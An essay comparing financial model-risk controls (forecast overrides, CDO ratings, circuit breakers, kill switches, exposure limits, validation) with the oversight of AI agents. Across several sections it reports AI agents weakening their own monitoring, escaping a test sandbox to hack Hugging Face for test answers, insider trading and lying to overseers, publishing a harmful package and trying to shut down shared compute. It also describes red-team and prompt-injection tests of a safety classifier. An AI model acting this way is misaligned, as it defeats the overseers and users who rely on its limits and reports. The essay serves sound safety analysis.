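These forecasts date from 2003–05, when the companies faced no shock on the scale of a pandemic. A manager who expects a sales promotion can look up what happened during the last one. In March 2020, a manager would have known about the lockdown, which was missing from the software's data, but would have had no earlier lockdown to compare it with. The study supports letting people adjust forecasts when they have information the model lacks, but it is much weaker evidence that they can judge how much an unprecedented event will matter.

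### Larger AAA tranches than the model allowed

Before the 2008 crisis, a rating agency's staff often overrode its model in the direction its customers wanted. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) uses data on 916 CDOs from one of the three major agencies, which it does not name. For each CDO, it compares the AAA share that the agency's main model would have allowed with the share the agency actually rated AAA.

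On average, the model allowed 63.4% of a CDO to be rated AAA, but the agency rated 75.5% AAA. This shrank the tranches that absorb losses before AAA investors from 36.6% of the CDO to 24.5%, cutting those investors' protection by about a third. The agency raised the AAA share in 84% of cases, and the average increase was largest in 2007.

Human judgement could have been useful here, since the model left out real differences between CDOs. The agencies said they also considered the manager's experience, insurance and access to emergency cash, but these factors explained almost none of the variation in the increases. The best predictor was how little AAA the model had allowed. The agency added an average of 26.8 percentage points where the model had allowed least, for a total of 69.4%, and practically nothing where it had allowed most, for a total of 85.3%.

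This pattern is partly arithmetic. If most CDOs end up about three-quarters AAA, those with the lowest model results must have received the largest increases. But a committee that judged each CDO on its merits would have had little reason to keep arriving at similar AAA shares.

The downgrades that followed are stronger evidence of harm. Each extra ten percentage points of AAA that staff added went with about 21% to 38% higher odds of a more severe downgrade by July 2009, depending on what else the test accounted for. If staff had added useful information, CDOs with larger increases should have held up at least as well as the others. Griffin and Tang controlled for the type of CDO in every test and for the year of issue in some, but they could not rule out that some other feature affected both the increases and the downgrades. The agency itself also decided when to downgrade.

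The agency had also loosened its threshold for AAA ratings. Its published standards set a maximum probability of default for each rating, but 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs before April 2007 met only its AA standard, according to the 2012 published version of Griffin and Tang's paper. New CDOs met the AAA standard from about April 2007, while the agency kept monitoring older CDOs against the looser standard. Griffin and Tang found no announcement of a change. Accounting for both the increases and the looser standard, they estimate that the AAA tranches deserved a BBB rating on average.

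Commercial pressure is a plausible reason that rating agencies overrode their models. CDOs typically needed a minimum rating to sell, and a bank that disliked one agency's rating could go to another. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (2013) found that agencies raised ratings above what their models supported when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient. AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one, so a second rating gave investors no extra safety.

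The model's figure was already too optimistic, so following it would not have prevented the CDO losses, but the agency's staff usually made the figure even more optimistic.

### Zillow's offers

It is less clear whether overrides contributed to the losses at Zillow's home-buying business. Zillow used a model to estimate what a home would sell for some months later, and based its offers on that estimate. In November 2021 it reported a write-down of about $304 million because it had bought homes for more than it then expected to sell them for. The company blamed the difficulty of forecasting house prices.

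Shareholders who sued Zillow in federal court in Seattle gave a different explanation, alleging that the company had added to the model's prices so that more homeowners would accept its offers. Zillow contested the suit. The court allowed part of it to proceed, but at that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim. The ruling therefore does not establish that staff raised the prices, or by how much.

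Zillow's losses could have come from the model's estimates or from managers' decisions to bid above them. Suppose the model valued a home at $400,000, managers offered $420,000, and the home sold for $400,000. The model was right and the override caused the loss. If the home sold for $370,000 instead, the model's error caused $30,000 of the loss and the override caused $20,000. Dividing Zillow's losses this way would require the model's original estimate, the offer and the sale price for each home, because a write-down for the whole business combines both kinds of error.

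### Conditions for a useful override

People improved on the models mainly when they had information the models lacked. The sales staff did better with larger changes to the forecasts, which probably rested on firmer information. They also did better with products whose sales were steadier. Without new information, people tend to see patterns in random movements. Fildes and colleagues cite experiments in which participants adjusted forecasts even when they had no information beyond what the software used.

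This condition may be harder to meet with AI, because a chatbot with web access can read the same news as the person checking its answers. A reviewer would more often have an advantage on facts that the AI cannot easily verify. In Anthropic's hacking exercises, for instance, an engineer could have inspected the network from outside and discovered that the agents were connected to the internet.

Having a stake in the result appears to make people's overrides worse. The rating agency earned money from the CDOs it rated, and banks' overlays rose with their profits. Sales and marketing staff attended the meetings that produced overly optimistic forecasts. None of these studies includes a comparable group with nothing to gain, so they cannot show how much better disinterested reviewers would have done.

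Companies also need to record their reasons if they want to learn from overrides. In a survey by Fildes and Goodwin, 69% of companies claimed to do so, but none of the four companies they observed did it effectively. The ECB found a similar problem at 44% of the banks it reviewed, where it was unclear who was responsible for which part of the process. But a record may not be enough to stop harmful overrides. In one of the experiments that Fildes and colleagues cite, people kept making adjustments even while a display showed them that these were reducing accuracy and costing them money.

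Even well-informed reviewers need time to review forecasts. The drug company held 17 forecast meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of managers' time. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people at such meetings adjust more of the forecasts they see early in the meeting and then tire. The retailer had four forecasters for more than 26,000 forecasts a week, so most went through unchanged.

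Banks can spend weeks on an overlay, but an AI agent may take hundreds of steps before anyone looks at its work. Claude Mythos 5 took about 1,400 actions before it published its harmful package. Reviewing each one for a minute would have taken more than 23 hours. Stock exchanges, where prices can collapse within minutes, halt trading automatically to give people time to think.

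## Halting AI systems and limiting the damage from their errors

An AI agent can send a payment or delete a database in seconds, much faster than a bank's credit committee or even a trading desk can respond to a faulty model. A supervisor who only watches the agent will therefore often be too late to prevent the damage.

If an agent issues a command every five seconds and its supervisor checks the screen every ten minutes, the agent may issue 120 more commands before the supervisor sees a mistake. Having the supervisor approve each command in advance would prevent this, but if every review took ten seconds, the agent would work at a third of its normal speed and the supervisor could do nothing else. The alternatives are to have a person review only the most important actions or to halt the agent automatically.

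### How carefully people check agents' requests

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask for permission before running many of its commands. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

That figure alone does not prove carelessness. If only one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers were told it was a coding study, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command that would never run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

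Anthropic was testing a replacement called auto mode, in which a program checks each command and blocks the risky ones. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Human reviewers caught only six of the 116 that it missed, so using both checks would have raised the total to 89.6%. If their errors had been independent, the reviewers would have caught about 16. The program and the reviewers therefore tended to miss the same commands, probably because some looked less dangerous than others.

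Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was about to make auto mode the default. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk, and a developer responsible for customers' data might check more carefully. But many users bypass permission checks in everyday work. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks off, and nearly half of active command-line users have set rules that let the agent run almost any command without asking.

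Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, perhaps for different kinds of work, and an AI model graded the harm.

People pay more attention to some requests than to others. When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time. Many of those rejections must concern taste or misunderstood instructions rather than danger, but they show that people are reading the plans. Similarly, when the sales forecasters changed software's predictions, their large changes were more reliable than their small ones. A firm with limited staff time would probably do better to ask its staff for a few important decisions than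 for hundreds of minor ones.

Financial regulators have moved in that direction. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published 12 draft practices for AI in June 2026. Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026) lists board oversight, data, performance and human oversight among the areas they cover. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, the limits of human review at scale shaped the draft's recommendations on oversight.

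The FSB issued its final guidance on 15 October. According to Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), the FSB advises firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval, and to supervise higher-risk uses more closely. The FSB also dropped a recommendation to treat AI as "synthetic employees", and warned instead that agents "do not reason like humans". The guidance is not legally binding.

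A well-chosen trigger gives reviewers time to be careful. If an agent makes 2,000 payments a day and only the largest 1% need approval, a reviewer has 20 decisions to make and can spend ten minutes on each. But the trigger should depend on facts that software outside the agent can check, such as the size of a payment or the destination of a file. Claude Mythos 5 was almost certain that its surroundings were simulated by the time it published its harmful package, so a rule to ask when unsure would not have stopped it. Required approval for anything sent to a public software library would have applied regardless of what the model believed.

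### The flash crash and the five-second pause

Exchanges use rules called circuit breakers to halt trading automatically when prices move too far or too fast. One halted a market for five seconds during the flash crash of 6 May 2010.

The report by two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the crash to the market for E-minis, futures contracts that follow the S&P 500 share index. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report at length and adds an analysis of trading by every account in that market.

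At 2:32 pm, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shares against a fall. It used a program with a sales target each minute of 9% of the contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. If volume rose from 20,000 contracts a minute to 100,000, the target would rise from 1,800 to 9,000. Volume often rises in a panic, so a program like this can sell fastest when buyers are scarce.

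By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. The remaining offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number they covered at the start of the day. At its average pace of about 2,700 contracts a minute, the program alone could have used up those offers in under half a minute.

The Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted the market at 2:45:28 under a rule called Stop Logic. Many traders leave stop orders, which are instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. Each sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next one. Stop Logic pauses the market when such a chain would move the price by more than 6 index points, a little over half a percent at the time. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange did not execute any. It then reopened the market with an auction to find a new starting price, as it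 does each morning.

Trading resumed at 2:45:33 and the price stabilised. By 3:08 it was nearly back to its level before the fall. But the pause did not protect other markets. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. Many of these trades came from small investors' orders.

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credited the pause with starting the recovery by giving traders time to place new orders. The company was praising its own safeguard, and it is impossible to tell from one episode what would have happened without it. But the market clearly needed new buyers who were willing to hold the contracts. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the intermediaries, traders who normally buy and resell within the day, never held more than 6,000 contracts in total, 8% of what the fund wanted to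 sell. The fastest of them traded during the crash much as they had on the previous three days.

Investors were probably willing to buy because the fall had come largely from a burst of selling. If bad news had justified the lower price, a five-second pause would have changed little. After the crash, an official advisory committee judged that the pause had worked well but could be too short after a major news event, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. Bloomberg's *Flood of U.S. Futures Selling Forces CME Group to Halt Trading* describes a later evening when E-minis fell 1.9% soon after opening and the exchange halted trading again. Shares had just dropped 3.2% in a day, and few investors wanted to buy.

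Pausing an AI agent is also not enough, because it may well repeat its mistake if it restarts with the same instructions and history. The equivalent of a new buyer would be a person, or a fresh copy of the model, who examines the evidence before the work continues. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from its incident, they recognised most of it as real.

The futures exchange could rely on its pause partly because no trader controlled the software that imposed it. An AI agent with broad access to a company's computers might be able to change the system meant to halt it. OpenAI reported in 2026 that some of its agents had weakened their own monitoring.

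### Kill switches and stand-in banks

A kill switch stops a system until someone decides to restart it, whereas the exchange's pause ended automatically. In a speech on 30 June, *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, raised the possibility of a market-wide kill switch. She said that relying on a person to approve every action by an agent was "unlikely to be realistic", and that existing rules were not written with autonomous agents in mind.

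Breeden was concerned that trading agents might react alike to the same trigger and make a fall in prices worse. The Bank of England is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, on simulations to identify which features of an agent's design cause this behaviour. She said such work could also explore whether markets need circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models cause a collapse.

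When a bank fails financially, deposit insurance protects its customers' money. The largest banks also issue debt whose holders take losses so that the bank can keep operating. Breeden asked whether banks need similar protection for when a cyberattack disables their computers. One bank might take over another's basic functions, as Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme has provided for since 2022. Key firms might also need a completely separate backup system, or the ability to rebuild their main systems quickly from scratch.

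These measures are at an early stage. Seers described them in a report for Reuters as under consideration, and Breeden posed them as questions without proposing any rules. They may not be needed immediately. Seers cites a survey in which 52% of finance firms already used AI agents, but trading firms mostly gave them lower-risk work such as research. In April the Bank's Financial Policy Committee had concluded that firms were not yet using agents in ways that threatened the whole system, though it warned that this could change rapidly (Bruce, 2026, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*).

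A kill switch for AI traders would be harder to design than the exchange's pause. The pause stopped everyone, so the exchange didn't have to know who was causing the trouble. To stop only AI agents, an exchange would have to know which orders came from them, and firms would need to label those orders honestly.

Stopping the agents would also remove buyers. If a market has 100 sell orders and 60 buy orders, and agents placed 70 of the sell orders and 40 of the buy orders, stopping them leaves 30 sell orders and 20 buy orders. The gap shrinks from 40 orders to 10, but so few orders remain that one large order could move the price sharply. The agents' owners would also still hold whatever the agents had bought, including through trades that were only half completed.

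### When stopping also does harm

Markets can tolerate short halts. In 2010 the E-mini market already closed for 15 minutes of maintenance every day. Hospitals and power grids have no such break, and halting an AI system there can injure people even if the system was working correctly.

A hypothetical emergency department receives 30 patients an hour. Its staff can treat 36 an hour with an AI system that sorts patients by urgency and writes up notes, but only 20 without it. If the hospital halts the system for six hours, 60 patients will be waiting at the end. After the system returns, staff will need ten hours to clear the queue.

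Whether to halt depends on three quantities. Let p be the probability that the system is seriously wrong, L the harm that a halt would then prevent, and C the harm that the halt itself would cause. A halt is worthwhile if

p × L > C

Suppose a faulty system would do $1 million of damage. If a halt costs $10,000, people should stop the system once they think the chance of a fault exceeds 1%. If a halt costs $400,000, they should wait until the chance exceeds 40%, and by then much of the damage may already have happened. So automatic halts with sensitive triggers and frequent false alarms may suit a market, but they would work badly in a hospital, where a halt can do more harm. A hospital would gain more by making halts less harmful, for example by keeping enough trained staff to manage without the AI.

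A power grid has to keep supply equal to demand from moment to moment. If an AI agent that adjusts power stations' output stops, every station stays at its last setting while demand keeps changing. A safe halt therefore has to hand control at once to something else, such as a simple automatic controller, that can cope with the conditions that made the AI fail.

The danger of halting a software agent depends on when it stops. An agent that stops halfway through moving a customer database could leave some records in the old system and some in the new one. Engineers can avoid this by having the agent work on a copy and switching to it only when it is complete. Security fixes are harder to manage because both delaying and installing them carry risks. Breeden points out that attackers can study a published fix to find the weakness it repairs, so delay is dangerous. But a fix can also cause disruption,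 as a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike did in 2024. Halting an agent that installs fixes would block harmful updates, but it would also block the fixes that systems need.

Operators can often stop part of a system instead of all of it. In one case at Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down programs across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster, which would have ended other people's work on hundreds of AI chips. Auto mode blocked the destructive commands without ending the session. Operators can also let an agent continue to advise while people carry out the actions. According to Breeden, most shopping agents already work this way. This would be a practical response to a suspected fault as long as there are enough people to do the work.

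### Capital and limits on exposure

All of these controls require a person or program to notice that something is wrong. Banks also have safeguards that limit the damage from an error nobody has noticed or understood.

Capital is money from a bank's owners that absorbs losses before depositors do. Under the Basel rules of 1996, a bank whose ten-day value-at-risk averaged $10 million had to hold at least three times that amount, $30 million, against its trading losses. If the true figure was $20 million, this capital still covered it, whatever caused the model's error, but it was too small if the true figure was $40 million. A multiplier also gives little protection when the model leaves out a risk entirely, as happened before the trading losses of 2007–09.

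The closest equivalent for an AI agent is the money of the company that uses or supplies it. A bank's capital already absorbs losses from its trading agents, as it does losses from its human traders. In other cases, it may be unclear who has to pay. Breeden lists liability for agents' mistaken or fraudulent payments among the biggest unsettled questions.

A dedicated reserve for AI errors would also require an estimate of losses to multiply by a safety factor. A bank can compare its value-at-risk with about 250 daily trading results a year, but an agent that does a different job every day produces no such series of comparable losses. Money also can't undo some harms, such as the leak of someone's medical records.

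A limit on exposure works without an estimate of how likely a loss is. If a shopping agent can spend at most $2,000 a day, its owner cannot lose more than that each day, however badly the agent misjudges. Such limits need to cover groups as well as individuals. If 10,000 people use agents built on the same model and a shared error affects them all on the same day, they could lose $20 million even though nobody has exceeded their own limit.

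For agents that do more than spend money, the closest equivalent to a spending limit is a restriction on what they can access and do. Auto mode, for example, is designed never to approve certain listed actions, such as sending a user's passwords to an outside address. But these restrictions have no common unit like the dollar. A single command can erase a database, and an agent allowed to run Python programs can in practice do almost anything. Restrictions can also fail. Reuters reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. In Anthropic's hacking exercises, the agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet but never were.

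### Independent validation and fallback procedures

Banks usually have specialists check a model before its first use. The current US guidance is *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve and two other banking regulators issued on 17 April to replace guidance from 2011. Under the guidance, the people who check a model should have relevant expertise, enough independence to be objective and enough standing in the organisation to bring about changes. They should compare the model's output with actual outcomes and keep doing so as conditions change. If a bank urgently needs a model before the checks are complete, it should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

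The regulators also recommend assessing models together, because several may rely on the same data or assumptions and fail at the same time. They apply the same principles to models a bank buys, even though the supplier may not disclose the code or data.

This guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators call novel and rapidly evolving. They leave each bank to choose controls for these systems through its general risk management. A US bank therefore has detailed official advice on checking a scorecard with a dozen inputs, but not on checking an agent that can write and run its own programs. In May, Leung (2026) wrote in *OCC, Fed, and FDIC Just Replaced SR 11-7* that the regulators planned a separate request for information on AI model risk.

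Even for the models it covers, the guidance is fairly mild. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators will not criticize a bank just for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of models leads to legal violations or unsafe practices.

The nearest equivalent for AI developers is testing by outside specialists. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks attacking the program behind auto mode with invented examples of dangerous behaviour. Anthropic then strengthened the program, and Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The share of attacks the program missed fell from 12% to 7%. Keeping some attacks secret was good practice because Anthropic could not tune the program to them.

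Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether hidden instructions in web pages and files could take control of its agents. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three recent Claude models in auto mode. This evidence is limited because the attempts consisted of only 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times. Even if attacks worked in 4% of all such scenarios, a sample of 72 would have about a one-in-twenty chance of including no scenario where they worked. Trajectory Labs had also optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so an attacker who targeted the newer models might do better.

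The outside testers had the expertise US regulators ask for, and probably enough independence to find faults. They could not stop the launch, which was Anthropic's decision. They also tested for attacks people had already imagined. A bank can compare a credit model's predictions with years of repayments, but a two-week test provides little evidence of how an agent will behave in conditions nobody has encountered.

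Even a well-tested model can fail, so a firm needs another way to do the work. The Financial Stability Board's *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models* (2026) summarises a letter in which the board's chair, Andrew Bailey, called for financial institutions to have robust response and recovery plans and for their most important suppliers to be resilient.

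If auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and the agent can't make progress, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission. The user then has to spot dangerous commands, and the testers who did this in Anthropic's experiment caught 13.6% of them. A user who knows that auto mode has just blocked three actions may be more alert than the testers were, but Anthropic does not report testing this.

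Another company's model can serve as a backup during an outage but may make the same mistakes as the first. A simple rule or a trained person is less likely to repeat those mistakes, but is slower or less capable in ordinary conditions. People can also lose their skills if they never use them. A hospital could work without its AI system for one shift a month, which would keep staff in practice and let the hospital measure how many patients they can treat without the system.

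## Where the comparison with financial models breaks down

Lessons from financial models apply to AI systems only where both fail similarly, and general-purpose AI differs from a credit model in at least eight ways. Some of these differences make AI safer than the financial record suggests, and others make it more dangerous.

### Reading about a shock

Unlike a scorecard, an AI agent can look up the news, and the best agents now estimate ordinary economic statistics about as well as professional economists do. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, had four agents estimate sixteen US statistics, such as inflation and housing starts, every hour in the weeks before their official release. Because the figures were not yet public, the agents could not have memorised them.

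An agent that matches the median forecast of the economists Bloomberg surveys gets a main score of zero. The score gives more weight to statistics that have moved share prices more in the past. GPT-5 scored 0.004, which is a tie, and the other three agents scored somewhat lower. The best agents beat the economists on production and housing, but the economists were better on inflation.

An AI agent can respond to news, whereas a credit model stays the same until somebody enters new data. GPT-5's estimate of US inflation for March 2026 stayed at around 2.7% through early April. On 8 April it jumped to about 3% within hours, close to the figure the government published two days later. Also on 8 April, an official report showed petrol stocks falling faster than expected, and the Federal Reserve published minutes warning that inflation might rise. Either could have prompted the change.

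Agents can also read too much into the news. In July and August 2026, Zhao and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone and as a team with a coordinator, a researcher and an independent checker. Alone, it predicted gaps between official figures and economists' forecasts that were about one and a half times the actual gaps, and got the direction right only 38% of the time. The team predicted much smaller gaps, got the direction right 54% of the time and scored slightly above the economists.

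*LGB+* (2026), a comparison of forecasting methods, notes that when a change of policy pushes the economy into a new pattern, judgement and current information give human forecasters an edge over purely statistical methods. But in 2021 forecasters with both still missed the largest rise in US inflation in about four decades. The AI agents that mistook the internet for a simulation also had plenty of evidence to the contrary. So the ability to read makes AI safer than a scorecard when the news is fairly easy to interpret, such as a report of a petrol shortage, but it helps less when the reader has to give up an assumption.

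### Past crises in the training data

The analysts who rated subprime mortgages could check whether their data included a national fall in house prices, and it did not. A language model's training data includes histories of the Great Depression, the inflation of the 1970s and the crash of 2008, so a fall in house prices is not out of distribution for the model in the ordinary sense. But a history of a crisis is much less precise than a lender's records. It may explain why banks failed without giving the default rate for each credit score.

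The inflation of 2021 shows how much a forecast can depend on which period of history it draws on. *Who Saw It Coming?* (Stevanović, 2026) compares forecasts made that year with what happened.

| Forecast of US inflation in 2021 | Average |
|---|---|
| Congressional Budget Office | 2.65% |
| Simple statistical model, fitted to the full history | About 3.5% |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | 3.89% |
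| Same statistical model, corrected with its errors from 1978–79 | 6.83% |
| Actual | 6.93% |

The full history did include the 1970s, but decades of stable prices outweighed them. The correction adds the model's errors from 1978–79, when it also predicted too little inflation. People's memories of the 1970s had a similar effect. In February 2021 the typical American over 60 expected inflation of 4.0% over the next year, compared with 3.0% for the typical American under 40.

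Stevanović then asked Claude and ChatGPT to forecast inflation in the role of an experienced, young or neutral economist, using data up to four different dates. With the earliest data, the models forecast higher inflation as the experienced economist than as the young one, and the gap narrowed with later data. Each model had the same training data in both roles, so training on accounts of the 1970s did not by itself produce the higher numbers, and the prompt affected how much those accounts influenced the forecasts.

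The models' training data also covered 2021. Stevanović assumes that this knowledge changed every character's forecast by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the differences between them. The assumption could fail if describing a character as having long experience made a model more likely to give high inflation as the right answer. Choosing the 1970s as the precedent is also easier in hindsight, although supply shortages and rising commodity prices were already visible in December 2020. A forecaster who always expected a repeat of the 1970s would have been wrong for most of the following decades.

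It is unclear whether broad training data make AI safer. Broader data are more likely to contain a useful precedent, but nobody can be sure that the model will use it. Operating boundaries like those that banks set for credit models would not help much, because a language model's boundaries would include nearly everything people have written about and give little indication of where its answers are reliable.

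### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

When a credit model fails, it produces a wrong number, whereas an AI agent can fail by skilfully pursuing the wrong goal. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization if the agent learned a goal that earned high rewards in training but differs from the intended one in new conditions.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experimental demonstrations. The researchers trained agents by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns rewards. In a video game called CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin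 and ran to the end.

In training, "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earned the same rewards, so the agent could not learn from the rewards which goal its designers meant. Going right was apparently easier to learn. Similar things happened in three other games.

| Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese always in the top right corner of a maze | Cheese in a random place | Went to the top right corner |
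| Reward for reaching a yellow line | A yellow gem and a red line | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
| Reward for opening chests, with keys scarce | Keys plentiful | Tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests |

Langosco and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the agent earns little reward and its path is easier to explain as the pursuit of some goal than as aimless behaviour, so an agent that merely bumps into walls would not count. They argue that goal misgeneralization could be more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent can use its skills to reach outcomes that a clumsy one never would.

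When 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent became much more likely to pursue the coin. An agent that ignored the coin in such training would lose at most 0.2 points per level on average (2% of 10), but that was enough to separate the two goals, which thousands of different level layouts had not done. The change worked because the researchers knew what to vary, which the developers of a general-purpose agent often will not know.

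Later training does not necessarily remove a wrong goal. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, some with one goal and some with two in succession. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects. The agents' choices were fairly consistent, since a single score for each object predicted about 90% of the preferences in pairs not used to calculate the scores. Goals from the first stage still influenced agents after the second, and reversing the order of the stages could change the result. Developers also train language models in stages, but results from these small maze agents are only weak evidence about such models.

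Related research has found that further training a language model on a narrow set of examples, such as harmful advice, can make it misbehave on unrelated tasks. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) discusses both this and goal misgeneralization as cases of models generalizing in ways their developers did not intend.

Another example, from outside the laboratory, is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Danielsson (2026) reports in the lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence* that two OpenAI models exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get the answers to a test of their hacking ability. The models were highly competent, but they pursued a good result instead of doing the test as intended.

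This may not be goal misgeneralization in the strict sense. If training rewarded passing tests by any means, the models did what they were rewarded for. Researchers call that specification gaming, and the remedy is to correct the reward. If training rewarded only honest solutions, the models learned the wrong goal from a correct reward, as in CoinRun. Outsiders who don't know how a company trained its models can't tell which happened.

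Developers can at least explain a goal to a language model in words, which they couldn't do with the CoinRun agent. But instructions can conflict, and the model then has to choose between them. Danielsson cites an experiment by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2024), who told a language model to obey securities law and maximise profits. After receiving a private tip, the model illegally traded on it and lied to its overseers. The comparison with finance makes AI look safer than it is in this respect, because a scorecard can't plan or carry out such actions.

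### Recognising a test

A credit scorecard gives an applicant the same score whether a tester or a lender enters the details. An AI model may behave differently if it recognises a test, and some models do consider whether they are being tested. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a model reasoned at length about whether its surroundings were real.

If models behave better when they recognise a test, the results are weaker evidence of safety than they appear. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 independent trials and sees no dangerous behaviour. If the true rate were 0.3%, this would happen only about 5% of the time, so the developer can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. But suppose the model recognises 900 of the trials as tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 100 are evidence of how it behaves in real use, and they would show no dangerous behaviour about 5% of the time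 even if the true rate were 3%. The developer can then be fairly confident only that the rate is below 3%, a limit ten times higher, and cannot tell this from the results.

The opposite mistake also does harm, because a model that wrongly believes it is in a test may take less care, as Mythos 5 did when it treated real computers as part of an exercise. So teaching models to assume they are always in a test would not solve the problem. Replaying records of real work, as Anthropic did after the incidents, is probably a more realistic test than an invented scenario.

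Banks have gamed tests too, but people did it rather than the models. In a stress test, a bank calculates what it would lose in a scenario that its supervisor chooses. Suppose the scenario is a fall in house prices, in which a bank's $100 million of mortgages would lose $10 million. The bank swaps them for bonds that would lose nothing if house prices fell but $15 million if interest rates rose. Its reported loss drops to zero, although its worst possible loss has increased.

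Danielsson expects AI to become very good at exploiting the rules for individual banks, because those rules are public and change slowly. A bank could use AI to adjust its portfolio to pass a stress test without breaking any law, and AI might also write the reports that supervisors read. AI therefore adds a second problem to the one supervisors already have, because a model might help a bank pass its tests and also behave differently when the model itself is tested. Both problems make AI less safe than the comparison with financial models suggests, though nobody knows by how much.

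### Errors that nobody counts

A lender eventually learns which borrowers defaulted, and some AI tasks have equally clear outcomes. Every estimate in the study by Zhao and colleagues could be checked against an official release, usually within weeks, and a programmer can often test AI-written code in seconds. For such tasks, people can find AI errors much sooner than errors in a mortgage model.

But many people use AI for work that has no official result, such as summarising a long report or advising on a business decision. A firm then counts only the errors that somebody notices:

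recorded error rate = true error rate × share of errors noticed

Suppose 2% of an agent's summaries contain a serious error and readers notice half of them, so the firm records an error rate of 1%. An unfamiliar event then raises the true rate to 6%, but readers also know little about the event and notice only a sixth of the errors, so the recorded rate stays at 1%. A bank whose credit model became less accurate in such an event would at least see the missed payments later.

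Training can make errors harder to notice. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that training on people's feedback may reward an agent for appearing correct instead of completing the task. One remedy is to train a second model to grade each step. The evidence that this works comes mainly from mathematics, where a grader can check each step, and it does not show that such a grader would notice an agent pursuing the wrong goal over a long task.

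Evaluators can sometimes estimate an error rate without knowing any of the right answers. Suppose two models answer the same yes-or-no questions, each is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. An evaluator who knows only the 18% disagreement rate can infer the 90% accuracy by assuming that the models are equally accurate and better than chance.

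The method fails when models share errors. Two models that are always wrong on the same questions never disagree, so the calculation would put their accuracy at 100%. Since language models often choose the same wrong answer, their agreement is likely to make them look more accurate than they are. For tasks without a record of outcomes, an AI system is less safe than a credit model with the same error rate, because the system's owner may never find out it has failed.

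### Harms without a backstop

A central bank can lend to a bank that runs short of cash, and deposit insurance repays customers if that bank fails. Most losses in finance are also monetary, so payments can compensate the victims, at least in principle, but they can't compensate a patient who dies because of a wrong diagnosis.

Even in finance, existing backstops may be too slow for AI. Suppose a bank has $10 billion in cash and its customers' AI agents withdraw $2 billion an hour. The bank will run out of cash in five hours, but officials may need a day to approve an emergency loan. Danielsson recommends lending facilities that open automatically in *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability*. A facility set to open when the bank's cash fell to $4 billion would open after three hours. He also argues that AI systems are more likely to withdraw money if they predict that help won't arrive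 in time, so a slow backstop can make a run more likely.

Banks may take more risks if they know that emergency lending is automatic, and a false rumour could trigger the loans. In 1814 a man in uniform brought false news to Dover that Napoleon was dead, and prices in London rose before anyone discovered the fraud. Fake video of a failing bank could now cause a run within minutes.

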